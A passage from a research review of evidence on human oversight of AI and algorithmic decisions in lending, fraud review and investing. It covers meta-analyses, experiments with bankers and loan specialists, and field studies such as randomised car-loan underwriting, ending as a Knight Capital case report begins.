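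The real averages were similar. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The averaging method accounted for several results coming from the same experiment, rather than counting each as a separate experiment. The comparison with the better performer slightly understates how well the combination did, because the higher of two measured scores is sometimes higher only by chance.

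The overall average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, human review would add less as a bank's model improves, as theory predicts.

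The type of work also mattered. Humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions (−0.27) and slightly better on creative tasks such as writing (0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. A co-pilot may therefore be more useful for drafting a loan proposal than for deciding whether to approve the loan.

### Language-model assistants

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35), so generative AI has not removed the problem. The loss was larger than in the earlier analysis, but this does not show that teamwork has got worse, because the confidence intervals overlap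 and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without eight unusual experiments.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. A bank can use the rest to judge whether a co-pilot helps its underwriters, but not whether it would do better without underwriters. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. A model from another company checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong numbers in the extracted data.

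People and AI did better together when they handled separate parts of a task. A bank could have a language model extract figures from a company's accounts while an underwriter judges the business, instead of having both judge the whole loan. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no such effect. Experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that explanations help.

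A language model can make a bad recommendation sound convincing. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes research in which people screening innovation proposals made fewer "productive overrides", or correct rejections of flawed advice, when given narrative explanations. Accepting an argument without checking it is a form of automation bias. OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, a vendor's summary of a study with 528 participants, reports that people screening job applicants almost perfectly copied a language model's racial bias.

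Loan officers may be harder to persuade than people screening fictional candidates. Su et al. (2025) registered a randomised trial to test this in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*. They planned to train general AI models on a bank's past loans, then compare three groups: loan officers who can consult the resulting assistant, officers working alone, and the assistant working alone.

### Bankers overseeing fair and biased advice

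The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment, which recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The bankers chose borrowers, and the human resources staff chose job candidates.

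The applicants were 528 members of the public. As borrowers, each received a loan worth €4.30, tripled it in a guaranteed investment and decided how much to send back. The researchers used the results to train models to predict which applicants would be the best choices. A "generic" model used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality, and its accuracy for loans was 85%, compared with about 92% for the generic model.

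Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw grades from the fair model and a third saw grades from the generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Bankers earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers had sent back, so they had a reason to choose well.

The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. Most of them would have earned more by always following either model. Those with advice earned no more than those without it.

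Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. People often become averse after seeing an algorithm make a mistake, but that cannot be the main reason here, because participants complained that they had no feedback on the AI's performance. In interviews, some said they could judge individual cases better and doubted that software could rate an interview. Low use of advice also occurs outside banking. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, cites an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

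The professionals in the study favoured women when they worked alone. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The AI had only a modest influence on each choice, but this was enough to pass on the model's bias, despite the warning. EU Policy Lab (2024), a Commission account of the study, concluded that overseers largely ignored the AI, which is true of most individual choices but does not account for the shift in the overall results.

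The reviewers also had biases. Before the test, 60% said they preferred German applicants, and people in each country tended to favour their own nationality. These preferences affected reviewers' choices about as much when they had the fair model as when they had no model. A bank that removes bias from its model can therefore reintroduce some into its decisions by giving reviewers the final say.

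The experiment used game loans of €4.30, which are a poor substitute for mortgages, and participants could not refuse both applicants in a pair. The researchers also trained their models on the same 528 applicants and kept no separate test group, which may exaggerate what the professionals lost by ignoring the advice. Oversight can reduce bias in other settings. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found in recruiting data that recruiters who chose among an AI's recommendations raised a gender fairness score to 0.791, from at most 0.699 for the recommendations alone.

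### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Two experiments tested explanations on professional payment reviewers. The model in an online retailer's fraud system scored about 82% of payments as safe enough to approve automatically and 3% as risky enough to block. Analysts reviewed the uncertain ones and some that other rules had flagged.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three professional analysts review payments to a retailer for fraud. The analysts first saw only the payment details, then the model's score as well, and finally the six most important factors according to a post-hoc explanation method. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test with the same analysts under more realistic conditions, using the real fraud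 rate of 15% instead of an artificial 50% and letting analysts refer doubtful payments to a senior colleague. They also estimated the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions.

| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per payment | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds per payment | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 9.5% |
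| Details and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Details, score and a genuine explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 58–67 | 9.7–11.6% |
| Details, score and randomly chosen factors | not tested | not tested | 83% | 56 | 9.0% |
| Details, score and irrelevant factors | not tested | not tested | 81% | 62 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 test, the score made analysts faster but reduced their accuracy almost to that of a coin toss. Explanations seemed to restore some of that accuracy, though the improvement could have been due to chance. In the more realistic test, the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding genuine explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and worked no better than showing randomly chosen factors or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.

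The explanations did make analysts more confident, so a manager who only asked them whether the explanations helped would have got the wrong answer. Analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and of 27% to 36% with genuine explanations.

Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is uncommon. An analyst who approved every payment in a sample with 15% fraud would be 85% accurate, better than any group in the table, but would catch no fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured results in money. The score saved time but did not clearly reduce losses, and analysts who had it caught only about half of the fraud.

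With only three analysts, one unusual person could have influenced all the results. The analysts also saw the different kinds of information in the same order, so some of the gain in speed may have come from practice. The experiments used payments for which the model's predictions were uncertain, so they test the selective review that many firms use but provide little evidence about review of high-confidence decisions.

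### Loan specialists who see less and decide better

A simpler display had a larger effect than explanations in a test with lending staff. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 professional loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or refuse simplified versions of real applications, with a bonus of 10 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only the application. Another also saw the AI's full score for how likely the applicant was to repay. The remaining groups learned only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

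Specialists who saw the AI's score as a yes or no, with the threshold at 50%, did best. They were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the full score.

Showing people less information can improve their decisions when they do not use all of it well. Suppose an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying. When right and wrong decisions count equally, as in this experiment, approval is the better choice, but an officer who distrusts the AI may still refuse. If the officer learns only that the score is above 50%, they will see the applicant as an average member of a group that includes people at 80% or 90%, and are more likely to approve.

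The improvement closed 40% of the gap between specialists with the full score and the best possible decisions, leaving about 6 points. The best possible decisions in this experiment were the AI's own, because the application contained no useful information that the AI had missed. Even with the best co-pilot display, specialists were therefore less accurate than full automation would have been.

With the AI's help, male specialists improved nearly four times as much as female specialists, although both groups did equally well without it. More experienced specialists started from a higher level but improved less. Those who thought they had insights the AI lacked also improved less. A bank might naturally choose senior staff as reviewers, but in this experiment senior staff made less use of good advice.

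### Overrides when money is at stake

Reviewers may also avoid information that would make a profitable decision uncomfortable. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans from an American lender. According to Recruiting News Network, they saw pairs of borrowers, one with a predicted default risk below 10% and the other above 90%. They could follow the AI, approve both loans, or look at an explanation before deciding.

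When explanations showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants overrode it more often, even though following it would have been more profitable. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They were less reluctant to see the explanations when Chan described them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details.

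The result is a warning for banks that pay reviewers for good loan outcomes, because the bonus gives reviewers a reason not to find out that the model discriminates, which the bank may employ them partly to notice. A bonus for well-documented overrides might work better, but Chan varied pay for repayment and did not test such a bonus.

Overriding an AI more often does not always improve decisions. ScienceBlog reports a study in which participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of task-relevant factors. Those overrides were no more accurate, and neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than no explanation. Participants reacted to the word "gender" but could not tell which recommendations gender had distorted.

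### Can consumers spot a wrong refusal?

Laws that let customers contest decisions make the customer a kind of reviewer. *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA by Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), tested how well 8,860 UK adults could review loan decisions. Participants imagined being each of five loan applicants and decided whether to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. They knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

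Two of the five decisions were right. In a third, the algorithm used false data that showed a debt collection account the applicant did not have. In the other two, its logic was faulty. It based one decision only on past debt collection, although the applicant earned £180,000, and left income out of the other, although the applicant earned £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. A "data list" showed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants. A "factor list" showed only the characteristics the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the approximate share of correct judgements.

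| Decision | Data list | Factor list | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Refusal based on false data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Refusal based on one factor only | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant factor | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| **All five decisions** | **82%** | **79%** | **78%** | **75%** |

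Participants were good at spotting false data whichever explanation they received. They were much worse at spotting bad logic, and the more they learned about the algorithm, the worse they did. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it but forgot to ask whether the rule made sense. Extra detail may also have distracted them. Yet 72% of those with the data list felt confident about challenging a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups.

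The finding complicates the case for interpretable models. A lender that sends a refused customer its exact rule is as transparent as possible, but seeing the rule may make the customer less likely to challenge it if it is bad. This may not apply to a bank's own validators, who are trained and can test a rule on thousands of past loans.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether explanations in general help or hurt. The "correct" answers for the two cases of bad logic came from the researchers' own simplified model, and a lender might reasonably refuse someone with a high income and a recent debt collection. At least 94% of participants accepted the refusal that was right, so they were not simply challenging every refusal.

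### Other ways to improve review

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from showing reviewers confidence scores, which estimate how likely the AI's advice is to be correct, perhaps because people who misjudge the advice also misjudge the scores.

Reviewers could also decide before they see the AI's advice, so that it cannot influence their first reading of the file. Participants in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) judged loan applications this way and could then change their minds. This method shows clearly who follows the AI, but because everybody decided first, the study cannot show whether deciding first improves decisions.

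A firm can also combine a person's judgement with an AI's without asking the person to review the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than doctors alone or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes that partly cancelled out. A lender could average independent estimates from an underwriter and a model, but it would gain little if both relied on the same credit file.

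These experiments are least informative about the effects of boredom. Reviewers who rarely find a mistake tend to stop looking for one, but three of the five decisions in the FCA test were wrong, and half the payments in the 2021 fraud test were fraudulent. Sessions are also short. Participants in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) judged eight practice loans and then eight more. An officer who reviews 240 cases a day with a model that is wrong on 1% of them encounters two or three errors a day, and could easily miss them for reasons that a half-hour test would not reveal.

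Firms could keep reviewers alert by planting errors, as airports do when they insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. None of the finance experiments above tested this. Firms could also use planted errors to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. If an officer catches 20 of 50, the true catch rate is probably between about 28% and 54%. But the easiest errors to plant are false data, such as a changed income figure, and the FCA experiment suggests that people catch those far more often than faulty logic. A bank that planted only false data could therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors in general.

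### Why real reviewers might do better

The best objection to these experiments is that they remove the main reason for having a reviewer. The Joint Research Centre deliberately gave its models only information that the professionals could also see. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists likewise knew nothing useful that the AI lacked. A real loan officer may have evidence that the model lacks, and in theory this is when review helps most. Dreyfuss and Hoong reply that AI systems increasingly have access to everything the officer sees, including video of interviews. Their reply is more convincing for a standard credit card application than for a loan to a family business whose owner the officer has known for ten years.

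Lack of training is a weaker objection to these tests, because the bankers, fraud analysts and loan specialists who took part did similar work in real life. It does apply to many of the experiments in the meta-analyses. In the 2026 update, people recruited through online task platforms benefited less from generative AI than others did, so experiments that rely on them may understate what trained staff would gain. Still, untrained people have some ability to tell good advice from bad. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), 121 online participants judging loans followed correct recommendations more often than incorrect ones, even without explanations.

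Real reviewers are also accountable for their decisions, while a participant who approves a bad loan in an experiment loses 10 cents. Accountability could make reviewers more careful or just more defensive. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, which suggests that their behaviour at work depends heavily on what the employer rewards.

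Average accuracy can also be misleading because some errors matter more than others. Vaccaro and colleagues note that human review may be worthwhile if it prevents a few disastrous mistakes, even if it adds more small ones. For example, a reviewer who makes 20 mistakes costing $2,000 each but stops one fraudulent loan of $500,000 saves the bank a net $460,000. An experiment with 12 equally important choices per person would show only the lower accuracy.

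Bankers may also use their authority more sensibly at work than these results suggest. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with a large European savings bank, found no evidence that bankers with the final say inefficiently overrode the AI's investment advice.

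## Field studies of automated and human decisions

Most experiments leave out much of a loan officer's working life, such as meeting borrowers, earning commission and getting tired. Field studies include it, as well as real repayments and defaults. In the largest randomised comparison, a car lender earned more from loans underwritten by software than from those underwritten by people. People did better when they had information the model lacked, and probably also after the pandemic made the models' data outdated.

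### Car loans assigned at random

One of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced automated underwriting in 2013 but kept its human underwriters. It sent each application to one or the other at random, with equal odds. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed about 2 million applications, which led to roughly 140,000 loans. The borrowers were risky and paid an average interest rate of about 19%.

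The software used an interpretable model. According to the appendix to Jansen and colleagues' paper, it entered each borrower's characteristics into an equation whose weights came from a regression, much like a scorecard. The lender compared this fairly simple model with human underwriters, who had some discretion but followed written guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate.

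Profit on the human-underwritten loans was 26.4% of the amount lent. The machine-underwritten loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, or about $400 on a $15,000 loan. They were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%. But their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher, so some of the lender's gain came from charging borrowers more.

The way the lender paid its human underwriters was part of their problem. They earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment based on how their loans performed. Car dealers collect offers from several lenders, so an underwriter who wants the contract has a reason to offer a low rate. This lender required special approval and a higher rate when a risky borrower wanted a loan above 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters made an unusually large number of loans just below that limit, and these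 went to riskier borrowers at lower rates. Among loans just below the limit, the machine's loans were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than the humans' loans, and Jansen and colleagues estimated that the machine's profit was 7.5 points higher.

Humans and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the machine did better on loans whose outcomes were hard to predict. Its advantage was about 4.2 points for borrowers with both a low credit score and high debts relative to income, compared with 1.8 points for other borrowers. This raises doubts about the common practice of automating easy cases and giving the difficult ones to people.

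The random assignment makes this unusually good evidence, but about 58,000 of the loans were still running, so the researchers had to estimate their future profit. On the roughly 19,000 loans whose original terms had ended, the machine's advantage was almost the same, at 2.5 points. Indarte (2021), in comments on *Rise of the Machines*, points out that the researchers lacked data on rejected applicants, which would have helped to confirm that the assignment was random. Indarte also asks whether software would do as well with small-business loans, where personal knowledge matters more. Higher profit per dollar lent may also not mean higher total profit, because a lender that charges more may win fewer contracts.

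An earlier study, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, estimates that automated scoring raised profit by about $1,000 per loan at another large car finance company. Roughly half of this gain came from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering larger loans to safer ones. Scoring also reduced the differences in profit between dealerships, perhaps because it made up for weak judgement at some of them.

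### When the economy changed

Car lenders differ in how much of their underwriting they automate. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) studied American car loans that lenders had bundled and sold to investors. It found that Capital One, CarMax and Ford Credit automated almost all of their underwriting, while Nissan's finance company underwrote more than half of its loans manually and Fifth Third Bank underwrote all of its loans manually. These shares barely changed between 2018 and 2022, so the lenders do not seem to have been at different stages of the same move to automation.

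Khoei suggests that some lenders keep underwriters in case economic conditions change suddenly, and tests this using the Covid-19 pandemic. Nissan and Volkswagen were much more likely to automate a decision once the applicant's credit score passed certain thresholds. At Nissan, the chance of automation jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers just above and just below a threshold are otherwise similar, so Khoei could compare automated and human decisions without a randomised experiment.

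Before the pandemic, automated and human underwriting performed about equally well near the thresholds. Khoei estimates that, among loans made after the pandemic began, automated ones were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years. Human underwriters had responded to the pandemic by approving smaller loans with shorter terms. They could also consider layoffs in a borrower's industry, or credit scores that were misleadingly high because lenders had let people postpone payments.

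The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The estimated difference is more than five times the default rate for all loans in the sample, only 2.7% of which defaulted within three years. The estimate also depends on a small group, because crossing a threshold changed the underwriting method for only about 8.5% of borrowers after Khoei adjusted for other differences. In a separate comparison, fully automated lenders did worse after the pandemic began than lenders that used both methods, especially with poorer borrowers. That supports the direction of the result, although the pandemic may have affected the two groups of lenders' customers differently.

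During the pandemic, lenders that used both human and automated underwriting sent only slightly more applications to people. Their existing underwriters were busy, and hiring took time. A lender that wants human underwriters as a safeguard in a crisis therefore has to employ enough of them in ordinary years, when they may generate less profit than the software would. Based on the randomised study's figures, a lender with $100 million of loans underwritten by people would give up about $2.7 million in profit.

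### Suppliers who could adjust a credit score

In the car-loan experiment, people and software worked separately. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when people can more easily adjust a model's recommendation. The 428 lenders in their study were suppliers that let business customers pay for goods after delivery. Each month, a company called Credit2B used a neural network to give the suppliers a credit score and recommended credit limit for each customer.

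The researchers randomly gave about half of the suppliers a slider on the Credit2B website and invited them to use it to raise or lower a customer's credit limit if they had private information. The other suppliers saw the recommendation without a slider. They could still lend more or less than recommended, but many needed a manager's approval, so the experiment compared more discretion with less.

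Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. Even so, late payments in their portfolios fell by 13% more than in the other group. Their customers' average score from Experian, a separate credit agency, also improved by two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

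The benefit of discretion came almost entirely from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. Discretion made no measurable difference for public companies or for private ones with accounts. A supplier might know from regular deliveries that a small workshop has just won a large order, but if the workshop announces the order online, a model may be able to use that information too. The suppliers' advantage may therefore shrink as models gain access to more data.

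Discretion increased credit risk among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Suppliers with the slider may have accepted this risk to win business, since their future orders grew by 68% more than those of the other group. That effect is very large for such a short experiment, and the estimate relies partly on customers' projections. Still, it shows why an override can look like a mistake when a researcher counts only late payments, because the model was trained to predict whether customers would pay on time, while the supplier also wanted to sell them goods.

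The researchers followed payments for only two months after the month they introduced the slider. Credit2B did not save the slider positions, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent. They chose the subgroups without registering a plan in advance, though earlier theories of lending had predicted several of the differences between them. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board.

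### Loan officers with the final say

At a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province, loan officers decided applications alone until 2020, and an AI decided them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped interest rates, so the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover expected losses, and the AI refused too many applications. The lender hired new loan officers and gave them the final decision.

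*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared loan officers' decisions with an AI's recommendations on about 18,500 loans that the officers had approved in 2024. The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much and on what terms. An officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
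|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 13,377 yuan | 13,153 yuan |

By the researchers' calculation, the loan officers' loans earned 1.7% less on average than they would have on the AI's terms. The officers improved the profit on 52% of loans, but a few very bad decisions brought the average down, and these are the rare disasters that human oversight is usually meant to prevent.

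The profit comparison is better evidence of when loan officers help than of whether the lender needs them, because it doesn't show what would have happened under full automation. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, so a lender that followed it would not have made them, but Chen and colleagues still counted the profit they would have earned on the AI's suggested terms. They also assumed that borrowers would have repaid the same share of the loan at the AI's higher interest rates, which probably overstates the AI's profit.

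Officers added more value when their notes contained facts the AI was unlikely to have. One officer wrote that a borrower's son was willing to share the interest payments, and another described supplier financing whose details did not appear in the online credit report. Officers did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they might still have had a weekly target to meet. They also did worse at the busiest hours and in the half hour before dinner.

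Complexity and tiredness together explained more of the variation in the officers' results than personal connections and targets did, and each pair explained more than the information in the officers' notes. In July 2024 the lender began to count defaults explicitly when it evaluated officers. After that, the information in their notes improved profit by more, and most of the effects of connections and targets weakened. But complexity and tiredness did more harm, perhaps because officers had to think harder about each loan. Lenders that improve incentives may therefore also need to reduce officers' workload.

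Loan officers may also decide better if their employer invites them to question the AI. In Tian Lu's field experiment, published as *The Power of Disagreement*, officers encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically made fairer and more accurate decisions (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026).

Studies of past lending differ on how much loan officers add. Chen and colleagues cite work by Liu on another small-business lender, where a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers. The officers used less of the recorded information and gave too much weight to the most striking details. Wang argues in *Can loan officers outperform computers* that lenders can earn the most by combining officers with models. Wang also warns that comparisons may be unfair to officers if the model uses later data, because an algorithm developed when the loans were made would probably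 have performed worse.

### Bias in automated and face-to-face lending

Automation can remove a loan officer's prejudice from a decision, but a model can reproduce unequal treatment in its data. Evidence from real lending is mixed and varies by type of loan.

Howell and colleagues studied the Paycheck Protection Program, under which the US government guaranteed loans to small businesses during the pandemic. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, they made more of these loans to Black-owned businesses. The banks bore no credit risk, so the study is good evidence that automation can make access to a lender fairer, but weaker evidence about models that predict default.

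Bartlett and colleagues compared the mortgage rates that similar borrowers of different ethnicity paid at online and traditional lenders. The gaps between ethnic groups were about the same at both types of lender for loans that the government-sponsored mortgage companies bought, but smaller at online lenders for some government-insured loans. Indarte also cites research by Fuster and colleagues showing that algorithmic lending can widen racial disparities. A more flexible model may identify risk more accurately overall and still raise the predicted risk of one group more than another's.

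Upstart, an American company that supplies lending models to banks, has one of the longest public records of highly automated consumer lending. It says it fully automates about nine in ten of its loans. In 2019 the CFPB published results in which Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Upstart ran the comparison itself, and because it compared two models, the results do not show how human underwriters would have done.

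The law firm Relman Colfax later reviewed Upstart's model under an agreement between the company and two advocacy groups. It found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones and looked for versions of the model that would narrow the gap. Its final report, in 2024, described an impasse with Upstart over whether such a version would be accurate enough to adopt. The gap does not by itself show that any of the model's risk estimates were wrong. The review showed that outsiders can test a complex model for unequal results and propose alternatives even when the model is not as easy to read as a scorecard, although they could not make the company accept their view of how much accuracy to give up.

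### A banker who makes advice easier to follow

Human involvement can make customers trust a decision more, which can be useful even if the decision itself is no better. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* describes a test of this at a large German savings bank in 2021. In the first stage, 27 bankers judged whether real personal loans were good investments, before and after seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases and were right about 3 percentage points less often than the AI's. That difference could easily have been chance, but the test was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

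In the second stage, 130 customers at two branches received €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. They decided once without advice and again after receiving it. The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups, which were told that the advice came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. Customers in the last two groups received the same advice, which bankers had produced with the AI's help.

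For the four loans where the AI and the banker with AI gave identical advice, customers followed it 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79% when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, the banker's involvement raised the rate by 15.5 percentage points after adjustment for other differences. The increase was 21 points for risky loans and 9 points for safer ones, though the 9-point increase could have been due to chance.

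Customers followed the advice about as often whether or not they knew that the banker had used AI, so they were probably not responding to the idea that a person and a machine make a strong team. A later online experiment with 100 people suggested that they followed the advice because of emotional trust. Participants felt more comfortable with the advice when a banker had taken part, and this comfort, rather than an expectation of greater accuracy, seemed to explain why they followed it.

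The researchers calculate that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by 45%. That figure uses a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to investments that lose nearly everything, so it does not mean that customers took home 45% more euros. Customers also invested money that the researchers had given them. The descriptions of the advisers differed in other ways too, since customers learned the AI's accuracy, for instance, but not the accuracy of the banker who appeared to work alone. The online experiment used more similar descriptions and identical advice, which makes these differences a less likely explanation for the main result.

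This gives banks a commercial reason to keep an adviser whose changes do not improve the advice, but it also creates a risk for customers. The AI and the banker–AI pair were each right on seven of the ten loans, so following their advice usually paid. If the advice had been poor, the same reassurance would have led more people to lose money. A customer who sees a banker's name on a recommendation may reasonably assume the banker made it safer, but there was no sign of that in this experiment.

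### Stock analysts and an AI that uses their forecasts

In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an AI to forecast share prices from company reports, industry trends and economic data. According to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), the AI's forecasts were more accurate than 54.5% of the price targets that analysts issued between 2001 and 2018. A simulated portfolio based on the disagreements between the AI and the analysts earned 8% to 14% a year more than expected for its risk.

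The AI did best when a company published a lot of clear information. Analysts were more likely to outperform the AI when a company was in financial distress or depended on assets that are hard to value, such as patents and brands. They also caught up with the AI over time, particularly when their employers had invested in AI and new kinds of data became available about the companies they covered.

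Combining the analysts' forecasts with the AI worked better than using either alone and greatly reduced the number of extreme errors. However, the AI made the final forecast, with the analysts' forecasts as an extra input, and nobody reviewed the result. A lender could try the same approach by having loan officers record what they learn from applicants and letting a model decide how much weight to give it. That would use the officers' private information while limiting their ability to approve loans for friends or to meet an end-of-week target.

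The researchers built the AI themselves and tested it on past data, and no firm relied on it at the time. Analysts may also have incentives to publish a target that is not their best guess, such as keeping good relations with the company. These incentives did not affect the AI, so part of its narrow lead may reflect the analysts' incentives more than their ability.

### Little independent evidence on insurance and language models

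There is little independent evidence on automated insurance decisions. Insurers report how much faster software drafts assessments or settles claims, but speed does not show whether the decisions are right. An insurer could test this by randomly assigning similar claims to software or staff, then comparing overpayments, successful appeals and the results of a later expert review.

The car-loan results are a poor guide to insurance claims. When a lender approves a bad loan, it eventually learns of the mistake through missed payments. If a customer doesn't appeal, an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may never discover the mistake, and its profit rises. In an experiment that measured only profit, the system that refused more valid claims could therefore appear better.

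Field evidence on language models in finance is also limited. The Zhejiang lender's AI includes them, but Chen and colleagues could not separate their effect from that of the rest of the system. The commercial banking trial that Su and colleagues registered in 2025 would test language models more directly. Firms' surveys provide much more evidence on the adoption of AI agents than on the quality of the resulting decisions.

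Most of the lending and investment systems in these field studies are old by current standards. The car lender launched its equation in 2013, Credit2B's experiment began in 2018 and the savings bank ran its test in 2021. Newer systems can read documents and conversations that those models could not use, which may reduce officers' advantage from private information. They may also make kinds of mistakes that an equation with fixed weights could not.

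### Why field and laboratory results differ

Unlike the reviewers in many laboratory tests, real suppliers and loan officers sometimes know things that the AI does not. This probably explains much of why the suppliers' adjustments with the slider helped, while the loan specialists in experiments would have done better by following the AI.

People in real jobs also have incentives to make bad decisions, and laboratory experiments rarely reproduce those incentives. Participants who are paid a few cents for each correct answer aren't protecting a commission or trying to catch up with a colleague. The car lender's underwriters may have understood that loans just below the 125% limit were risky, but they still had a reason to make them, and an explanation of the model would not have changed that. If a firm finds that its staff are making poor overrides, it should check how it pays them before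 it buys a better explanation tool.

The difficulty of a case poorly predicts whether a person will help. Car-loan underwriters did worst on the loans that were hardest to predict, and the Chinese officers added less value to complex applications. The suppliers, however, helped most with customers for whom the model had little data. This is probably because they had dealt with those customers themselves, while car-loan underwriters worked mainly from the application and credit file. As theory predicts, people seem to help most when they have evidence that the model lacks.

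## Case reports of failures with and without human control

Field studies measure how people and models perform over thousands of ordinary decisions, so they provide little evidence about rare failures that cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars. Regulators' orders, court papers and investigative reporting describe some of these failures in detail. In most of the best-documented cases, the system failed even though people were monitoring it or had to approve its output.

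### Knight Capital's staff could see the problem but did not stop it

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares in 2012. Its automated router split each large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The router ran on ordinary code that a programmer could read line by line, so the failure did not come from a black-box model.

The servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the new orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth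 server ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter to stop it.

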